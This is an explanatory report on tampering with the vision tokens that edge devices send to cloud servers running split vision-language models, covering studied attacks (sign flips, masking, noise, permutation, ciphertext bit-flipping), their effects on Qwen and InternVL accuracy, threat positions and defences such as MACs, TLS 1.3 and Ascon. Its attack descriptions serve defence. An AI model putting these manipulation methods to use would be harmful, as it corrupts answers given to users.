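# Detecting tampered intermediate representations in edge-cloud AI inference

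## How edge-cloud inference works and where its data can be altered

Edge-cloud inference splits one neural network across two machines. The edge device, a small machine near the user such as a phone, a camera or a robot's onboard computer, runs the first part of the model. It then sends the resulting numbers, called the intermediate representation, over a network to a cloud server. The server, a larger machine in a data centre, runs the rest of the model and returns an answer. Engineers split models like this when the whole model would be too big or too slow for the device, or when they would rather not upload the raw input.

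The drawback is that the model's intermediate results cross a network. Anyone who can alter them in transit can change the input to the rest of the model, and perhaps its answer. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Token Manipulation Attacks on Cloud-Edge Inference of Large Vision-Language Models*, altered a tenth of the transmitted vectors and cut one large model's accuracy on a benchmark from 88% to almost zero. They tested no defence, so their work does not show whether a server could detect such a change before it answers.

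### One question about one image

Suppose a user photographs a shop receipt and asks Qwen2.5-VL-3B for the total. Qwen2.5-VL-3B is a vision-language model, which means it takes images and text together and answers in text. It has about three billion parameters. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2025) describes its parts.

The edge device first resizes the photograph so that each side is a multiple of 28 pixels, then cuts it into patches 14 pixels wide. A vision encoder, here a transformer with 32 layers, turns each patch into a vector of 1,280 numbers. The projector then joins the vectors of four neighbouring patches end to end and converts them into a single vector of 2,048 numbers, the size that the language model accepts. Each of these final vectors is a token covering a square of 28 × 28 pixels. A photograph of 980 × 980 pixels gives 35 rows of 35 tokens, or 1,225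 in total. Zhang and colleagues report the same number as the average for this model on OCRBench, a benchmark for reading text in images.

The tokens form a matrix V with L = 1,225 rows and d = 2,048 columns. The device sends the server V instead of the photograph, along with the user's question in a template whose placeholders mark where the image belongs. The server converts the text into vectors of the same width, replaces the placeholders with the rows of V, and runs the language model over the whole sequence to generate the answer one word-piece at a time.

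At two bytes per number, V takes up 5.02 million bytes. Zhang and colleagues give this as 4.8 MB, evidently counting a megabyte as 1,048,576 bytes, and report that sending it takes 6.1 seconds over 4G and 1.7 seconds over 5G. These times appear to be calculated, not measured. *Hyperion* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which they cite for network conditions, measured average speeds of 6.3 megabits a second on 4G and 22.1 on 5G, and dividing 38.4 megabits (4.8 MB) by those speeds gives the reported times to within a millisecond. Real transfer times would vary with the signal but would still be on the order of seconds. The slowest attack that Zhang and colleagues timed took only 36 milliseconds to choose and alter its tokens, so a server that checked only for late arrivals would have little evidence of tampering.

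The tokens are larger than the picture they came from, since an uncompressed colour photograph of 980 × 980 pixels takes 2.9 million bytes, and they are far larger than a JPEG of it. Splitting this model at this point saves the server some computation, but it saves no bandwidth unless the device also drops some of the tokens or compresses them. In *LAST* (2026), a small model on the device selects the tokens relevant to the user's question, and only those are sent. *LAST* also moves the split, so that the device sends the encoder's output and the projector runs in the cloud. *Progressive Semantic Communication for Efficient Edge-Cloud Vision-Language Models* (Hsu, Cheng and Papagianni, 2026) compresses the tokens with a small extra network and expands them again on the server. Each choice changes what a normal transmission looks like, so a detector tuned to one design would probably need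 retuning for another.

Hsu and colleagues also built their system, using a much smaller model, SmolVLM-256M. They ran its vision encoder on an embedded NXP board and its language model on a server with a desktop graphics card. Over a link of 1 megabit a second, a request took 6.94 seconds with the model split, compared with 7.98 seconds with everything on the board and 9.32 seconds when the board sent uncompressed pixels to the server. The saving is modest, and ordinary image compression would have narrowed the gap with the all-cloud version. The board sends its features as JSON text inside an HTTP POST request, the kind of message a browser sends when someone submits a form. Plenty of existing equipment can read and forward such messages.

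### Other ways to cut a model

Much of the older work on split inference concerns convolutional networks, an earlier family of image models. Their intermediate features shrink from layer to layer, so splitting the network later leaves less data to send. Liang, Chang and colleagues point out in *Mercury* that a vision transformer keeps its tokens at a fixed size throughout, so a later split doesn't reduce the data sent. A convolutional network also sends a stack of grids, one for each learned filter, instead of tokens, so "a tenth of the tokens" has no exact equivalent there. Results about tampering with convolutional features are therefore a rough guide to tampering with tokens.

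A language model can also run on a chain of machines. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (2023) describes a system in which volunteers lend graphics cards and each volunteer's server holds some of the model's layers. Each server receives the hidden states (one vector per word-piece) from the server before it, applies its own layers and sends the result to the next. The model writes one word-piece at a time, so the whole chain runs again for each one. There are therefore many small messages to protect, rather than the one large message in the receipt example, and a different server could alter the data at each hop.

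### Four places where the data can change

The most familiar attacker sits on the link, for example by running the Wi-Fi access point that the device uses, and holds no keys. On an unencrypted link, this attacker can read both V and the question. If the two ends use TLS, the protocol that secures ordinary web traffic, the attacker gets only ciphertext. To go further, the attacker must break the cipher, forge a certificate or hijack a route, according to Luo, Zhang and colleagues in *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026). Zhang and colleagues also place their attacker on the link. Their attacker has no access to the model on either side of the cut but can read and rewrite the tokens. They don't mention channel encryption in their attack model, so the attack in that form needs a link that is unprotected or whose protection has failed. It would not work against some existing systems, such as the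 design in *Efficient and Privacy Aware Edge Cloud Collaborative Inference for Large Language Models* (2026), which encrypts the messages between device and cloud.

An attacker who can read the tokens can also work out which ones to alter. Leggio, Rossolini and Biondi (2026), in *Position Matters*, studied a vision transformer split after one of its blocks and trained a program to rebuild the original image from the tokens alone. The program identified which part of the image each token came from, even after the device had shuffled them, so shuffling would not reliably hide the tokens that cover the total in the receipt example. Their attacker needed images paired with their tokens for training, which implies some access to the device's half of the model. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker with less access.

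A relay that decrypts traffic can alter it much more easily. Requests to a cloud service seldom travel straight to the machine that runs the model. *AEX* (2026) notes that they may pass through gateways, reverse proxies, middleware that inserts default settings, logging components and third-party intermediaries. Many of these have to read messages to work. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) examines routers through which programs reach commercial language models. These routers end the client's TLS session and open a second one to the provider, so the full request exists as plaintext inside the router. Small devices that use the lightweight protocol CoAP face the same problem. The IETF, the body that standardises internet protocols, warned in its draft of *Object Security for Constrained RESTful Environments* that a CoAP proxy must terminate the encryption and can then manipulate any part of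 the payload.

Such a relay holds the session keys for both hops, so it can read everything in both directions without breaking any encryption. The tokens may therefore change between the hops even when both hops pass their own integrity checks. Message authentication between the device and the model's server relies on a key that only those two share, which the relay lacks. Luo and colleagues cite a probe of 428 routers on public markets in which nine injected code into responses and 17 accessed credentials that the investigators had planted. All of that traffic was text, so the probe is not evidence that anyone has tampered with vision tokens in the field. But a relay carrying vision tokens has the same access, and a person skimming a log would have a harder time spotting one wrong number in a matrix of 2.5 million than a wrong line of code.

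An attacker may control the edge device itself, through malware, theft or ownership. The attacker can then read the original photograph, the question and the weights of the encoder and projector, and can use every key with which the device identifies itself. Separate security hardware may prevent the attacker from copying a key, but not necessarily from using it. If the attacker alters the tokens before the device encrypts and signs its message, the message will still pass cryptographic checks. The attacker can also feed the encoder a different picture instead of altering the tokens. V is then computed correctly from a false image, so recomputing it from that image will not reveal the substitution.

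The remaining position exists only in chains and belongs to one of the workers. A worker can legitimately read the hidden states it receives, and it has the weights of its own layers and valid keys for its connections to its neighbours. It doesn't need access to the rest of the model. *VeriLLM* (2025) describes the threat of a worker that saves computation by reusing cached hidden states or making them up while appearing to do the job. The paper on the 2023 volunteer system describes the same risk if the system ever pays its contributors, and adds that a server might try to influence other people's outputs.

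The most direct experiments on dishonest workers come from training rather than inference. In *SENTINEL* (2026), 128 workers train a small language model together, and a quarter of the workers at each stage are malicious. Noise that does little harm in the gradients (the correction signals that flow backwards during training) can severely disrupt training when a worker adds it to the activations, which flow forwards. The size of that effect is weak evidence about inference with a finished model, but the result suggests that activations deserve the protection that designers have mostly reserved for gradients. Attribution, or identifying the machine that introduced an alteration, is a separate problem in chains of workers, because an operator who knows only that something went wrong among 128 workers cannot tell which to remove.

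### The manipulation budget

Zhang and colleagues restrict their attacker in a way that makes defences comparable. Write v₁, …, v_L for the tokens that the device sent and v̂₁, …, v̂_L for those that the server receives. The attacker chooses a set I of positions and must satisfy

|I| ≤ ρL, and v̂ᵢ = vᵢ for every i outside I,

where the received matrix V̂ keeps the shape L × d. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, is the manipulation budget. At ρ = 0.1 the attacker of the receipt example may alter 122 tokens (122.5, rounded down), while the other 1,103 arrive exactly as the device sent them. The text of the question also stays as it was, on the grounds that altered text is easier to detect.

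The altered matrix must keep the expected shape because a matrix of the wrong size would make the server's program fail and reveal the attack. The limit on the number of altered tokens is less firm. Zhang and colleagues argue that altering more tokens makes the attack easier to notice, but they ran no detector that could confirm this. Nothing physical stops an attacker who can change 122 tokens from changing all 1,225. The limit is best read as a way of setting how hard the attack is to detect, because more than a thousand unaltered tokens dilute most of the evidence of tampering.

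The budget also limits only how many tokens change, not how far each one may move. An attacker may negate a token, set it to zero or replace it with noise. Classic adversarial attacks on images usually change a great many pixels by amounts too small to see, so a defence designed for them may be a poor fit for large changes to a few tokens. The budget also doesn't describe every attacker, since a worker that invents hidden states to save computation has no reason to stop at a tenth of them.

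### What counts as catching it

A reference-free test checks whether the received tokens resemble normal ones. It needs stored information about normal tokens but nothing else about the current request. A reference-based check compares the received tokens with a trusted recomputation of them, or with a fingerprint of that recomputation (a short summary that stands in for the full matrix). For example, negating a token preserves its length, so a reference-free test that measures only length will pass it. Comparing the negated token with the true one reveals a difference of twice that length, which is hard to miss. A reference is hard to get because a trusted party must have both the image and the time to run the encoder. The comparison also needs a tolerance, because two uncompromised machines may round differently and produce slightly different numbers.

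Most detectors of either kind give each request a score and flag the request if its score passes a threshold. The detection rate is the share of altered requests flagged, and the false alarm rate is the share of clean requests flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both, so neither rate means much without the other. Even with a low false alarm rate, most flags can be wrong if few requests are altered. Suppose 10 requests in 10,000 are altered, and a detector has a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%. It will flag nine or ten altered requests and about 100 clean ones.

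Researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), a single figure that does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen altered request scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. AUROC is useful for ranking methods, but it can hide what an operator cares about, which is how many altered requests a detector catches at a given false alarm rate. Suppose one detector scores 90% of altered requests above every clean one and cannot tell the other 10% from clean requests. Its AUROC is 0.95. A second detector, whose scores for clean and altered requests follow two bell curves of equal width, can have the same AUROC. With the threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate, the first detector catches about 90% of altered requests and the second catches about half.

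False alarm rates per token and per request are not interchangeable. Some detectors judge each token separately, and a rate that seems low for one token can be far too high for a whole request. If a test wrongly flags one clean token in a thousand, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one token in 71% of clean requests of 1,225 tokens. To bring that down to 1% of requests, it would have to wrongly flag only one clean token in roughly 122,000. Neighbouring tokens in an image resemble each other, so real errors would cluster and the exact figures would change.

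## What altering a few tokens does to the model

Altering a tenth of the tokens can severely reduce one vision-language model's accuracy and barely affect another's. Zhang and colleagues tested six models from two open families, Qwen2.5-VL (3, 7 and 72 billion parameters) and InternVL3.5 (4, 8 and 38 billion). They measured each model's accuracy on four benchmarks before and after tampering. OCRBench is the closest match to the receipt example. MMBench covers general questions about pictures, HallusionBench tests for answers that the image does not support, and MathVista contains mathematical problems with figures.

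### Four alterations

In the basic attack, a program picks a tenth of the tokens at random and does one of four things to them:

- Masking replaces a token v with zeros.
- A sign flip replaces v with −v.
- Gaussian noise replaces v with v + ‖v‖ε, where ‖v‖ is the token's length and ε is a vector of d independent random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.
- Permutation moves the chosen tokens among their own positions so that none stays where it was. The numbers inside each token do not change.

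Zhang and colleagues say that scaling the noise by ‖v‖ makes it less conspicuous, but if their code follows the formula, the noise added to a token of 2,048 numbers is about 45 times as long as the token itself, and hardly anything of the original remains. This is because a vector of d such random numbers has a length of about √d before scaling.

The table gives the accuracy lost on MMBench, in percentage points, with 10% of the tokens altered.

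| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Permutation | Masking | Gaussian noise | Sign flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 76.54 | 0.15 | 2.40 | 26.77 | 74.53 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.87 | 0.31 | 55.18 | 17.41 | 79.87 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.39 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 55.96 | 88.16 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 81.03 | 1.47 | 1.00 | 2.78 | 53.79 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 83.20 | 2.17 | 1.78 | 3.09 | 3.48 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 86.99 | 1.24 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.53 |

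A sign flip lowers Qwen-72B's score from 88.39% to 0.23%, but InternVL-38B's only from 86.99% to 86.46%. On OCRBench, Qwen-72B drops from 84.0% to 2.0% and InternVL-38B from 86.6% to 82.3%. Qwen-3B, the model in the receipt example, drops from 78.9% to 35.7%. A sign flip usually lowers scores by a few more points when the tokens are chosen by optimisation instead of at random, and sometimes by much more. On HallusionBench, InternVL-38B's accuracy fell to 73.40% with random tokens and 52.31% with optimised ones.

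Permutation lowers accuracy by at most 4.1 points in every test except Qwen-72B on MathVista, where accuracy falls from 47.3% to 27.9%. Something other than tampering may have gone wrong in that test, because Qwen-72B's clean score on MathVista is nine points below that of the much smaller Qwen-3B. The smallest differences are also hard to interpret, because the published accuracies have no error bars. InternVL-4B scored 1.9 points higher on MathVista with a tenth of its tokens masked than with all of them intact, presumably by chance.

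HallusionBench uses yes-or-no questions, so random guessing would be right about half the time. The three InternVL models score between 53% and 55% when every image token is masked, but Qwen-3B and Qwen-7B score 0.00% with only a tenth of the tokens negated. The Qwen models probably stopped producing anything that the scoring program could read as yes or no, since it is very unlikely that they processed the image well enough to choose the wrong answer every time.

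If so, the person with the receipt would see gibberish or an empty reply and know that something had failed, though not why. A fluent answer with the wrong total would be harder to notice and could do more harm. Both count as errors in the accuracy figures, so these results don't show how often tampering leads to a plausible wrong answer.

### Why a wrong token can be worse than a missing one

Qwen-72B loses 0.08 points on MMBench when a tenth of its tokens are masked and 88.16 points when a tenth are negated. It can evidently answer most questions without a random tenth of the image, so the loss from negation must come from how the negated tokens affect the rest of the computation.

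The effect probably begins in attention, where each position in a language model gathers information from other positions. In its simplest form, attention gives each token a score s for how relevant it is to the current position, and a weight proportional to eˢ. Negating a token changes its score to −s, so a token with a score of −3 goes from a relative weight of 0.05, which gives it almost no influence, to a relative weight of 20. The content it passes on is also reversed. A masked token has a score of 0 and a relative weight of 1, but it passes on only zeros, so it dilutes the other tokens' contributions without adding anything false.

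This is only a sketch, because real models have extra terms in these calculations and repeat them over dozens of layers. It fits most of the results, but it doesn't explain why masking lowers Qwen-7B's score by 55 points on MMBench and only 8.7 on OCRBench, where one would expect missing pieces of the image to matter more. For the other five models, masking a tenth of the tokens lowers scores by at most 5.4 points on any benchmark, apart from Qwen-72B's doubtful MathVista results. A server that could find the altered tokens might therefore be able to discard them with little loss of accuracy.

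### Larger and smaller budgets

Zhang and colleagues repeated the basic attacks with budgets from 10% to 100%, in steps of 10 points. These are the accuracies, in per cent, of the largest model in each family on OCRBench:

| Model and alteration | Clean | 10% | 30% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-72B, permutation | 84.0 | 83.5 | 81.7 | 79.8 | 78.7 |
| Qwen-72B, masking | 84.0 | 82.9 | 73.0 | 65.3 | 2.4 |
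| Qwen-72B, Gaussian noise | 84.0 | 16.4 | 15.8 | 18.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-72B, sign flip | 84.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| InternVL-38B, permutation | 86.6 | 85.8 | 78.2 | 65.7 | 26.4 |
| InternVL-38B, masking | 86.6 | 85.7 | 82.2 | 76.5 | 2.1 |
| InternVL-38B, Gaussian noise | 86.6 | 84.2 | 80.4 | 71.0 | 1.7 |
| InternVL-38B, sign flip | 86.6 | 82.3 | 72.7 | 58.3 | 0.6 |

InternVL-38B's accuracy declines gradually under every alteration, and the model still answers more than half the questions correctly with half its tokens negated. Qwen-72B loses nearly all its accuracy once 10% of its tokens are negated.

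Permutation reverses the ranking. With every token out of place, Qwen-72B keeps most of its accuracy and InternVL-38B loses 60 points, possibly because the Qwen tokens carry more information about their original positions, so the language model depends less on their order. A program like the one Leggio and colleagues trained to locate shuffled tokens could test this, but nobody seems to have run one on these two families. The task matters too, since complete shuffling lowers InternVL-38B's score on MMBench by only 11 points. Reading a line of text presumably depends more on token order than recognising a dog does.

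The smallest budget tested was 10%. At that budget, sign flips lowered Qwen-72B's OCRBench score by 82 points, but the experiments don't show how few altered tokens are enough to cause that loss. In the receipt example, a 1% budget would be 12 tokens, which might ruin the answer or do nothing. The experiments also didn't measure the damage from altering a single token. This matters because a smaller change generally leaves less evidence for a detector to find.

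*Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that restores tokens instead of corrupting them. It starts with a blurred, noisy or badly lit photograph that makes a model answer wrongly, then resets selected tokens to the values they had for the clean photograph. Of the few hundred tokens the encoder produces per image, restoring the 12 to 23 most important gives half the benefit of restoring them all. Restoring tokens in random order takes four to fifteen times as many to get the same benefit.

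So a small set of well-chosen tokens can carry much of what the model needs, and an attacker might do a lot of damage by altering well under 10% of the tokens. This is an inference, since repairing a degraded image is not the same as corrupting a good one. The repair also stops working if it comes too late in the language model, apparently because earlier layers have already moved the useful information from the image positions to the text positions. If tampering behaves the same way, a worker late in a chain would gain little by altering only the image positions.

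*Seeing without Looking* (2026) also removes random image tokens before they reach the language model, in Qwen3-VL, LLaVA-1.5 and Gemma-3. It removes at least a quarter of them, so the range below 10% remains untested. Removing tokens also shortens the sequence, which would break the rule that a tampered matrix must keep its shape.

### Why the model families differ

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to model architecture and to the way each family combines images with text. They didn't test this, and the six models differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate a cause. The gap between the families is also less consistent than results from the largest models suggest. Sign flips lower InternVL-4B's OCRBench score by 63 points, about as much as Qwen-7B's, so an operator who chose InternVL for its robustness could still get a fragile model. The explanations that follow are all conjecture.

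Perhaps Qwen relies more heavily on a few special tokens. Transformers often have attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a lot of attention whatever they contain. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) examined several vision-language models and found that the language model pays more attention to tokens whose vectors are longer when they leave the vision encoder. The high-activation signals were notably weaker in InternVL-2.5, an earlier version of InternVL, than in the other models, which the study attributes to InternVL using the encoder's final layer instead of the one before it. However, *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that language models largely disregard the encoder's sinks and use a different small set of image tokens as sinks, so the evidence is mixed.

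Simple arithmetic also counts against this explanation. If the answer depended on five special tokens, a random tenth of the tokens would miss all five in 59% of requests (0.9⁵), and accuracy could not fall near zero. There would have to be about 44 special tokens for a random tenth to include at least one in 99% of requests. Qwen's collapse under random sign flips therefore suggests that a large share of its tokens are dangerous to negate.

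The length of the token vectors may matter more. *LatentLens* (2026) found that vision tokens are longer than text tokens in all the models it examined, often by a factor of 10 to 100. *The Unseen Bias* (2025) found a related effect in Qwen2-VL's vocabulary, where the markers that open and close an image have lengths of about 2.5 and 2.3, while no word-piece in the text-only version of the model exceeds about 1.03. In models of this type, each layer adds its output to the existing vector instead of replacing it, so a long vector changes direction slowly, and a long token that has been negated could stay reversed through many layers. For this to explain the gap, InternVL3.5 would need shorter vision tokens relative to its text tokens, or layers that correct negated ones faster.

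Numerical overflow might also explain the scores of exactly zero. Zhang and colleagues give the size of the transmitted tokens in FP16, a two-byte number format that cannot represent anything above 65,504. *LatentLens* reports vectors longer than 100,000 at image positions in some models, including one built on Qwen2-7B, although the individual numbers in the longest vectors were only in the thousands. If the server also computed in FP16, an altered token might push some intermediate result over the limit, and the model would then produce nonsense. Repeating the Qwen tests in a format with a wider range would be a simple way to check.

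There is also some evidence that resistance depends more on the language model than on the vision encoder. *Corrupted but Correct* (2026) describes attacks on Qwen2.5-VL-7B that made small changes to the pixels of 200 photographs, and traces the effect layer by layer. The language model amplified the corrupted signal for some images and suppressed it for others, so an average score for a model family may hide much of the variation between images. But a negated token is a much cruder disturbance than any these small pixel changes would produce.

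As of November 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the attack by Zhang and colleagues. *Where Hallucinations Live* (2026) comes fairly close. It applies noise, masking and permutation to the visual tokens of models that represent images with a fixed vocabulary of codes, and tests for changes in the models' internal activity. Masking half the tokens strengthens an early internal response to corruption in both models tested this way, VILA-U and Chameleon. The response doesn't depend on token order, which is compatible with the small losses from permutation at a 10% budget. The paper's noise is much weaker than that of Zhang and colleagues. The cosine similarity between its clean and noisy tokens is about 0.5 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions), whereas their formula would give about 0.02 for a token of 2,048 numbers.

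### Attacks on split image classifiers

Earlier attacks on split models targeted image classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list. These attacks altered either the whole intermediate representation or the image itself, so their success is weaker evidence about tampering with a few tokens.

*AdVAR-DNN* (Yousefi, Mounesan and Debroy, 2025) tested an attacker who sits between the device and the server and replaces the entire feature map with one from a generative model, equivalent to a token budget of 100%. The tests covered three convolutional classifiers, AlexNet, VGG19 and MobileNet, on small photographs from 100 classes, with four split points in each network. At full strength, the attack cut accuracy to 3% or less in 11 of the 12 cases. VGG19's accuracy fell from 82.2% to zero when the network was split at layer 20, but only to 42.45% when it was split at layer 16, so moving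 the split can greatly change the result.

Some of that damage occurred because Yousefi and colleagues' generative model copied the features poorly. When they passed the features through it without trying to change the label, VGG19's accuracy was still 78% at layer 20 but only 19% at layer 12. MobileNet's accuracy fell from its normal 69.4% to between 2% and 15.5%, so the attack could reduce it little further.

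Yousefi and colleagues claim that their attack has little or no probability of detection. They base this on the classifier's confidence in its wrong answers, which averaged about 0.99 for VGG19 at layer 20. But in three of their six printed examples, confidence in the wrong label is below 0.5, and in five it is lower than the confidence in the original label. More importantly, a confident answer doesn't show whether the altered features looked normal when they arrived, and they ran no detector on the features. *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (2026) later studied that problem.

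Rossolini, Baldi and colleagues (2024), in *Edge-Only Universal Adversarial Attacks in Distributed Learning*, altered the input instead. Their attacker knows the device's part of the model but not the server's, and computes a single pattern to add to every image. In one test, the pattern changed each colour value by at most 10 steps out of 255. ResNet50, a common convolutional classifier, fell to 33% accuracy on ImageNet when the attacker knew only the first quarter of the network's main body, and to 22% when the attacker knew all of it. MobileNetV2 fell to about 12% and 10% in the same two cases.

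The attack also worked on vision transformers, though less well when the attacker knew only the early layers. With a pattern aimed at one class, the small version scored 40% when the attacker knew the first quarter of the body and 13% when the attacker knew all of it, compared with 71.6% in the random baseline. The larger version scored 55% and 32%, compared with 76.1%. All these tests in effect feed the encoder a false picture, so neither a message authentication code nor a recomputation from that picture would reveal the attack.

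*Exploiting Edge Features for Transferable Adversarial Attacks in Distributed Machine Learning* (2025), from the same department in Pisa, shows that an attacker can benefit from just reading the features. The attacker uses intercepted features to train an imitation of the target model, then uses the imitation to design changes to input images. In one test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, access to the features raised the success rate against a ResNet56 classifier from 69% to 96% with one attack method and from 61% to 96% with another. The features reach the server unchanged, so an integrity check on the message would pass. Preventing this attack requires keeping the features secret, which a message authentication code alone does not do.

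## Authenticating tokens in transit

A message authentication code, or MAC, is a short tag that the sender computes from a message and a secret key. The receiver uses the same key to compute a tag from the message that arrived, then checks that it matches the tag received. An attacker who changes the message also needs a valid tag for the new version, which is infeasible to produce without the key. Authenticated encryption gives the same protection and also hides the message's contents.

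Both techniques are standard, and either would stop an attacker on the link from altering tokens unnoticed. They don't help if the attacker controls the device that holds the key. They are also awkward to use when a relay legitimately needs to change the tokens, or when the channel never delivers exact bits.

### Computing and checking the tag

In the receipt example, the device and the server could protect the token matrix V like this:

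1. They agree on a secret key K, usually through a handshake in which the device checks the server's certificate.
2. The device gives the request a number n that it has never used with this key.
3. It writes out one message m in a fixed order: n, the model version, the dimensions L and d, the length of the question, the question, and then the tokens v₁ to v_L.
4. It computes the tag t = MAC_K(m) and sends m and t.
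5. The server waits for the whole message, recomputes the tag, and checks that it matches and that n is new. Only then does it pass the tokens to the language model.

The tag covers the question because otherwise an attacker could change the answer by replacing "What is the total?" with another question, without altering the image. Including the lengths stops an attacker from moving the boundary between the question and the tokens. Including the request number prevents replay, in which an attacker records a message and resends it later with its valid tag.

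If the device computed a separate tag for each token without including its position, an attacker could swap two tokens along with their tags, and both tags would still verify. With one tag over the whole sequence, reordering tokens changes the message, just as flipping a sign does, so the tag would no longer verify.

This check works the same way whatever the manipulation budget. With a sound MAC, changing any part of the message gives a tag that looks unrelated to the old one, whether the attacker negates 122 tokens or changes the last bit of one number, so the attacker can only guess the new tag. A guess at a 128-bit tag succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 in 10³⁹, and a million guesses a second for a year would succeed with probability about 10⁻²⁵. Clean requests always pass if the network delivers the bits correctly. No detector that judges whether tokens look normal can both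 catch almost every change, however small, and pass every clean request.

These figures are calculations that assume a secret key and an unbroken algorithm. Nobody seems to have published a test of a MAC against the attack by Zhang and colleagues, but such a test would add little, since a MAC processes tokens like any other bytes.

### Why encryption alone is not enough

An attacker may not need to read the tokens to negate them. In FP16, the two-byte format that Zhang and colleagues assume, the first bit of each number is its sign. Many ciphers encrypt by combining the message with a stream of secret bits, so flipping one bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the decrypted message. An attacker who knew the layout of the message could therefore negate a token exactly by flipping its 2,048 sign bits. Negating 122 tokens takes 249,856 bit flips.

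Authenticated encryption prevents undetected changes to tokens in transit because the tag no longer matches if the data is altered. But the server must not use the decrypted tokens until it has checked the tag. A program that feeds tokens to the model as they arrive and checks the tag at the end could run the model on altered data before detecting the change.

### The cost for one photograph

In the receipt example, a 128-bit tag adds 16 bytes to about five million (0.0003%) and takes about 6 microseconds to send over 5G.

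Computing the tag takes longer. If the phone can authenticate a gigabyte per second, a plausible speed for a processor with built-in encryption instructions, computing the tag takes about 5 milliseconds, compared with 1.7 seconds for transmission on 5G and 6.1 seconds on 4G.

Microcontrollers, the small chips in devices like thermostats and sensors, are much slower. Ascon, a cipher designed for such devices, processes the matrix in 313,600 blocks of 16 bytes and scrambles its internal state for eight rounds after each block. If a round takes 100 clock cycles, a rough guess for a 32-bit chip, the job takes 251 million cycles, or 2.5 seconds at 100 MHz. That is longer than the 5G transmission, although the chip could send the first blocks while it processes later ones.

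However, that chip could not realistically produce the tokens. Each of the vision encoder's 32 attention layers applies four 1,280 × 1,280 matrices to 4,900 patches. This alone takes about a trillion multiplications, or nearly three hours on that chip at one per clock cycle. A device that can run the encoder in a reasonable time can easily compute the tag.

### TLS 1.3

Most developers would get this protection from TLS rather than build it themselves. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) specifies the current version, which is designed to prevent eavesdropping, tampering and message forgery. Unlike earlier versions, TLS 1.3 uses only authenticated encryption (Halfrost, *TLS 1.3 Record Protocol*). The bit-flipping attack therefore fails against any correctly implemented TLS 1.3 connection.

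TLS cuts the data into records of at most 16,384 bytes, so the token matrix needs at least 307 records. Each record typically has a 16-byte tag and a few bytes of other overhead, which add up to less than 7,000 bytes for the whole matrix. Both sides also count the records. According to Packt's *Per-record nonce*, the 64-bit counter starts at zero with each new key and goes up by one with every record read or written. The encryption of each record depends on the counter, so a check fails if an attacker repeats, removes or moves a record.

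Separate records let the server start processing the first tokens before the last ones arrive. The server should still check that it receives all L tokens, because an attacker can cut the connection early and leave the server with a genuine but incomplete matrix.

Some systems send data in independent packets to avoid waiting for lost ones, and use DTLS, a variant of TLS. The IETF describes DTLS 1.3 as providing the same security guarantees as TLS 1.3, except for order protection and non-replayability. An application that sends tokens this way should therefore include the request number and token positions in the protected data and check them itself.

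TLS protects tokens from tampering only if the device checks the server's certificate. If the device skips this check, an attacker can pose as the server, open a second connection to the real server, and alter the tokens before forwarding them. By default, TLS does not identify the device to the server. An operator who wants to accept tokens only from known devices must give each device a certificate or some other credential.

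### Ascon for small devices

Ordinary encryption can be too demanding for the smallest devices. NIST, the US standards agency, finalised a standard for them in August 2025 (NIST, 2025). It uses the Ascon family of algorithms, which researchers in Graz and Nijmegen and at the chipmaker Infineon developed in 2014. Cryptographers had examined Ascon for more than a decade before NIST finalised the standard, including in two public selection processes.

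The November 2024 draft of NIST's *Ascon-Based Lightweight Cryptography Standards for Constrained Devices* describes the authenticated cipher Ascon-AEAD128. The device fills a 320-bit state with a constant, a 128-bit key and a 128-bit nonce, a value it must never reuse with that key. It scrambles the state for 12 rounds and mixes in the key again. It then mixes in the associated data, which the tag protects but the cipher does not encrypt. The associated data could include the model version and matrix dimensions.

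The device then adds the tokens to the state 128 bits at a time. After each addition, part of the state becomes the next piece of ciphertext, and the device scrambles the state for eight more rounds. Finally, it mixes in the key, scrambles the state for 12 rounds, and takes the 128-bit tag from it. Changing a bit in any block alters the state used in every later step, and therefore the tag. If the tag is wrong, the decryption procedure returns "fail" instead of the tokens.

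The draft limits each key to 2⁵⁴ bytes, enough for about 3.6 billion requests like the receipt, or one a second for 114 years. A device is more likely to repeat a nonce than to reach this limit, for example if it loses its counter when the battery dies. According to the draft, repeating a nonce destroys confidentiality. Forgery remains hard as long as the device repeats any combination of nonce and associated data no more than 256 times.

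Short tags are a poor choice for messages of this size, because cutting the tag from 128 bits to 32 would save only 12 bytes out of five million. The draft allows 64-bit tags but, with them, permits only one failed decryption before the two sides must change the key, so an attacker could force a key change by corrupting a single message. The final standard lowers the minimum to 32 bits and advises a risk analysis for anything below 64, according to CyberMaterial's *NIST Issues Lightweight Crypto Standard*.

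The standard contains no separate MAC. Kerry McKay, who co-led the project, says in the announcement that NIST may add one later. Until then, a device that needs integrity but not secrecy can treat the tokens as associated data and encrypt an empty message. This produces a tag that authenticates the tokens, which remain unencrypted.

### The link that the attack requires

A working TLS connection would stop Zhang and colleagues' attack on the link, though they don't discuss this. It would also hide the token values that the optimised version of the attack needs to calculate how each change would disturb attention.

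A defence against an attacker confined to the link has existed for years, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that their findings show an urgent need for defences at the communication interface. They have shown how much damage can follow if a developer leaves that defence out, which is a good reason not to treat a link inside a factory or a home as safe.

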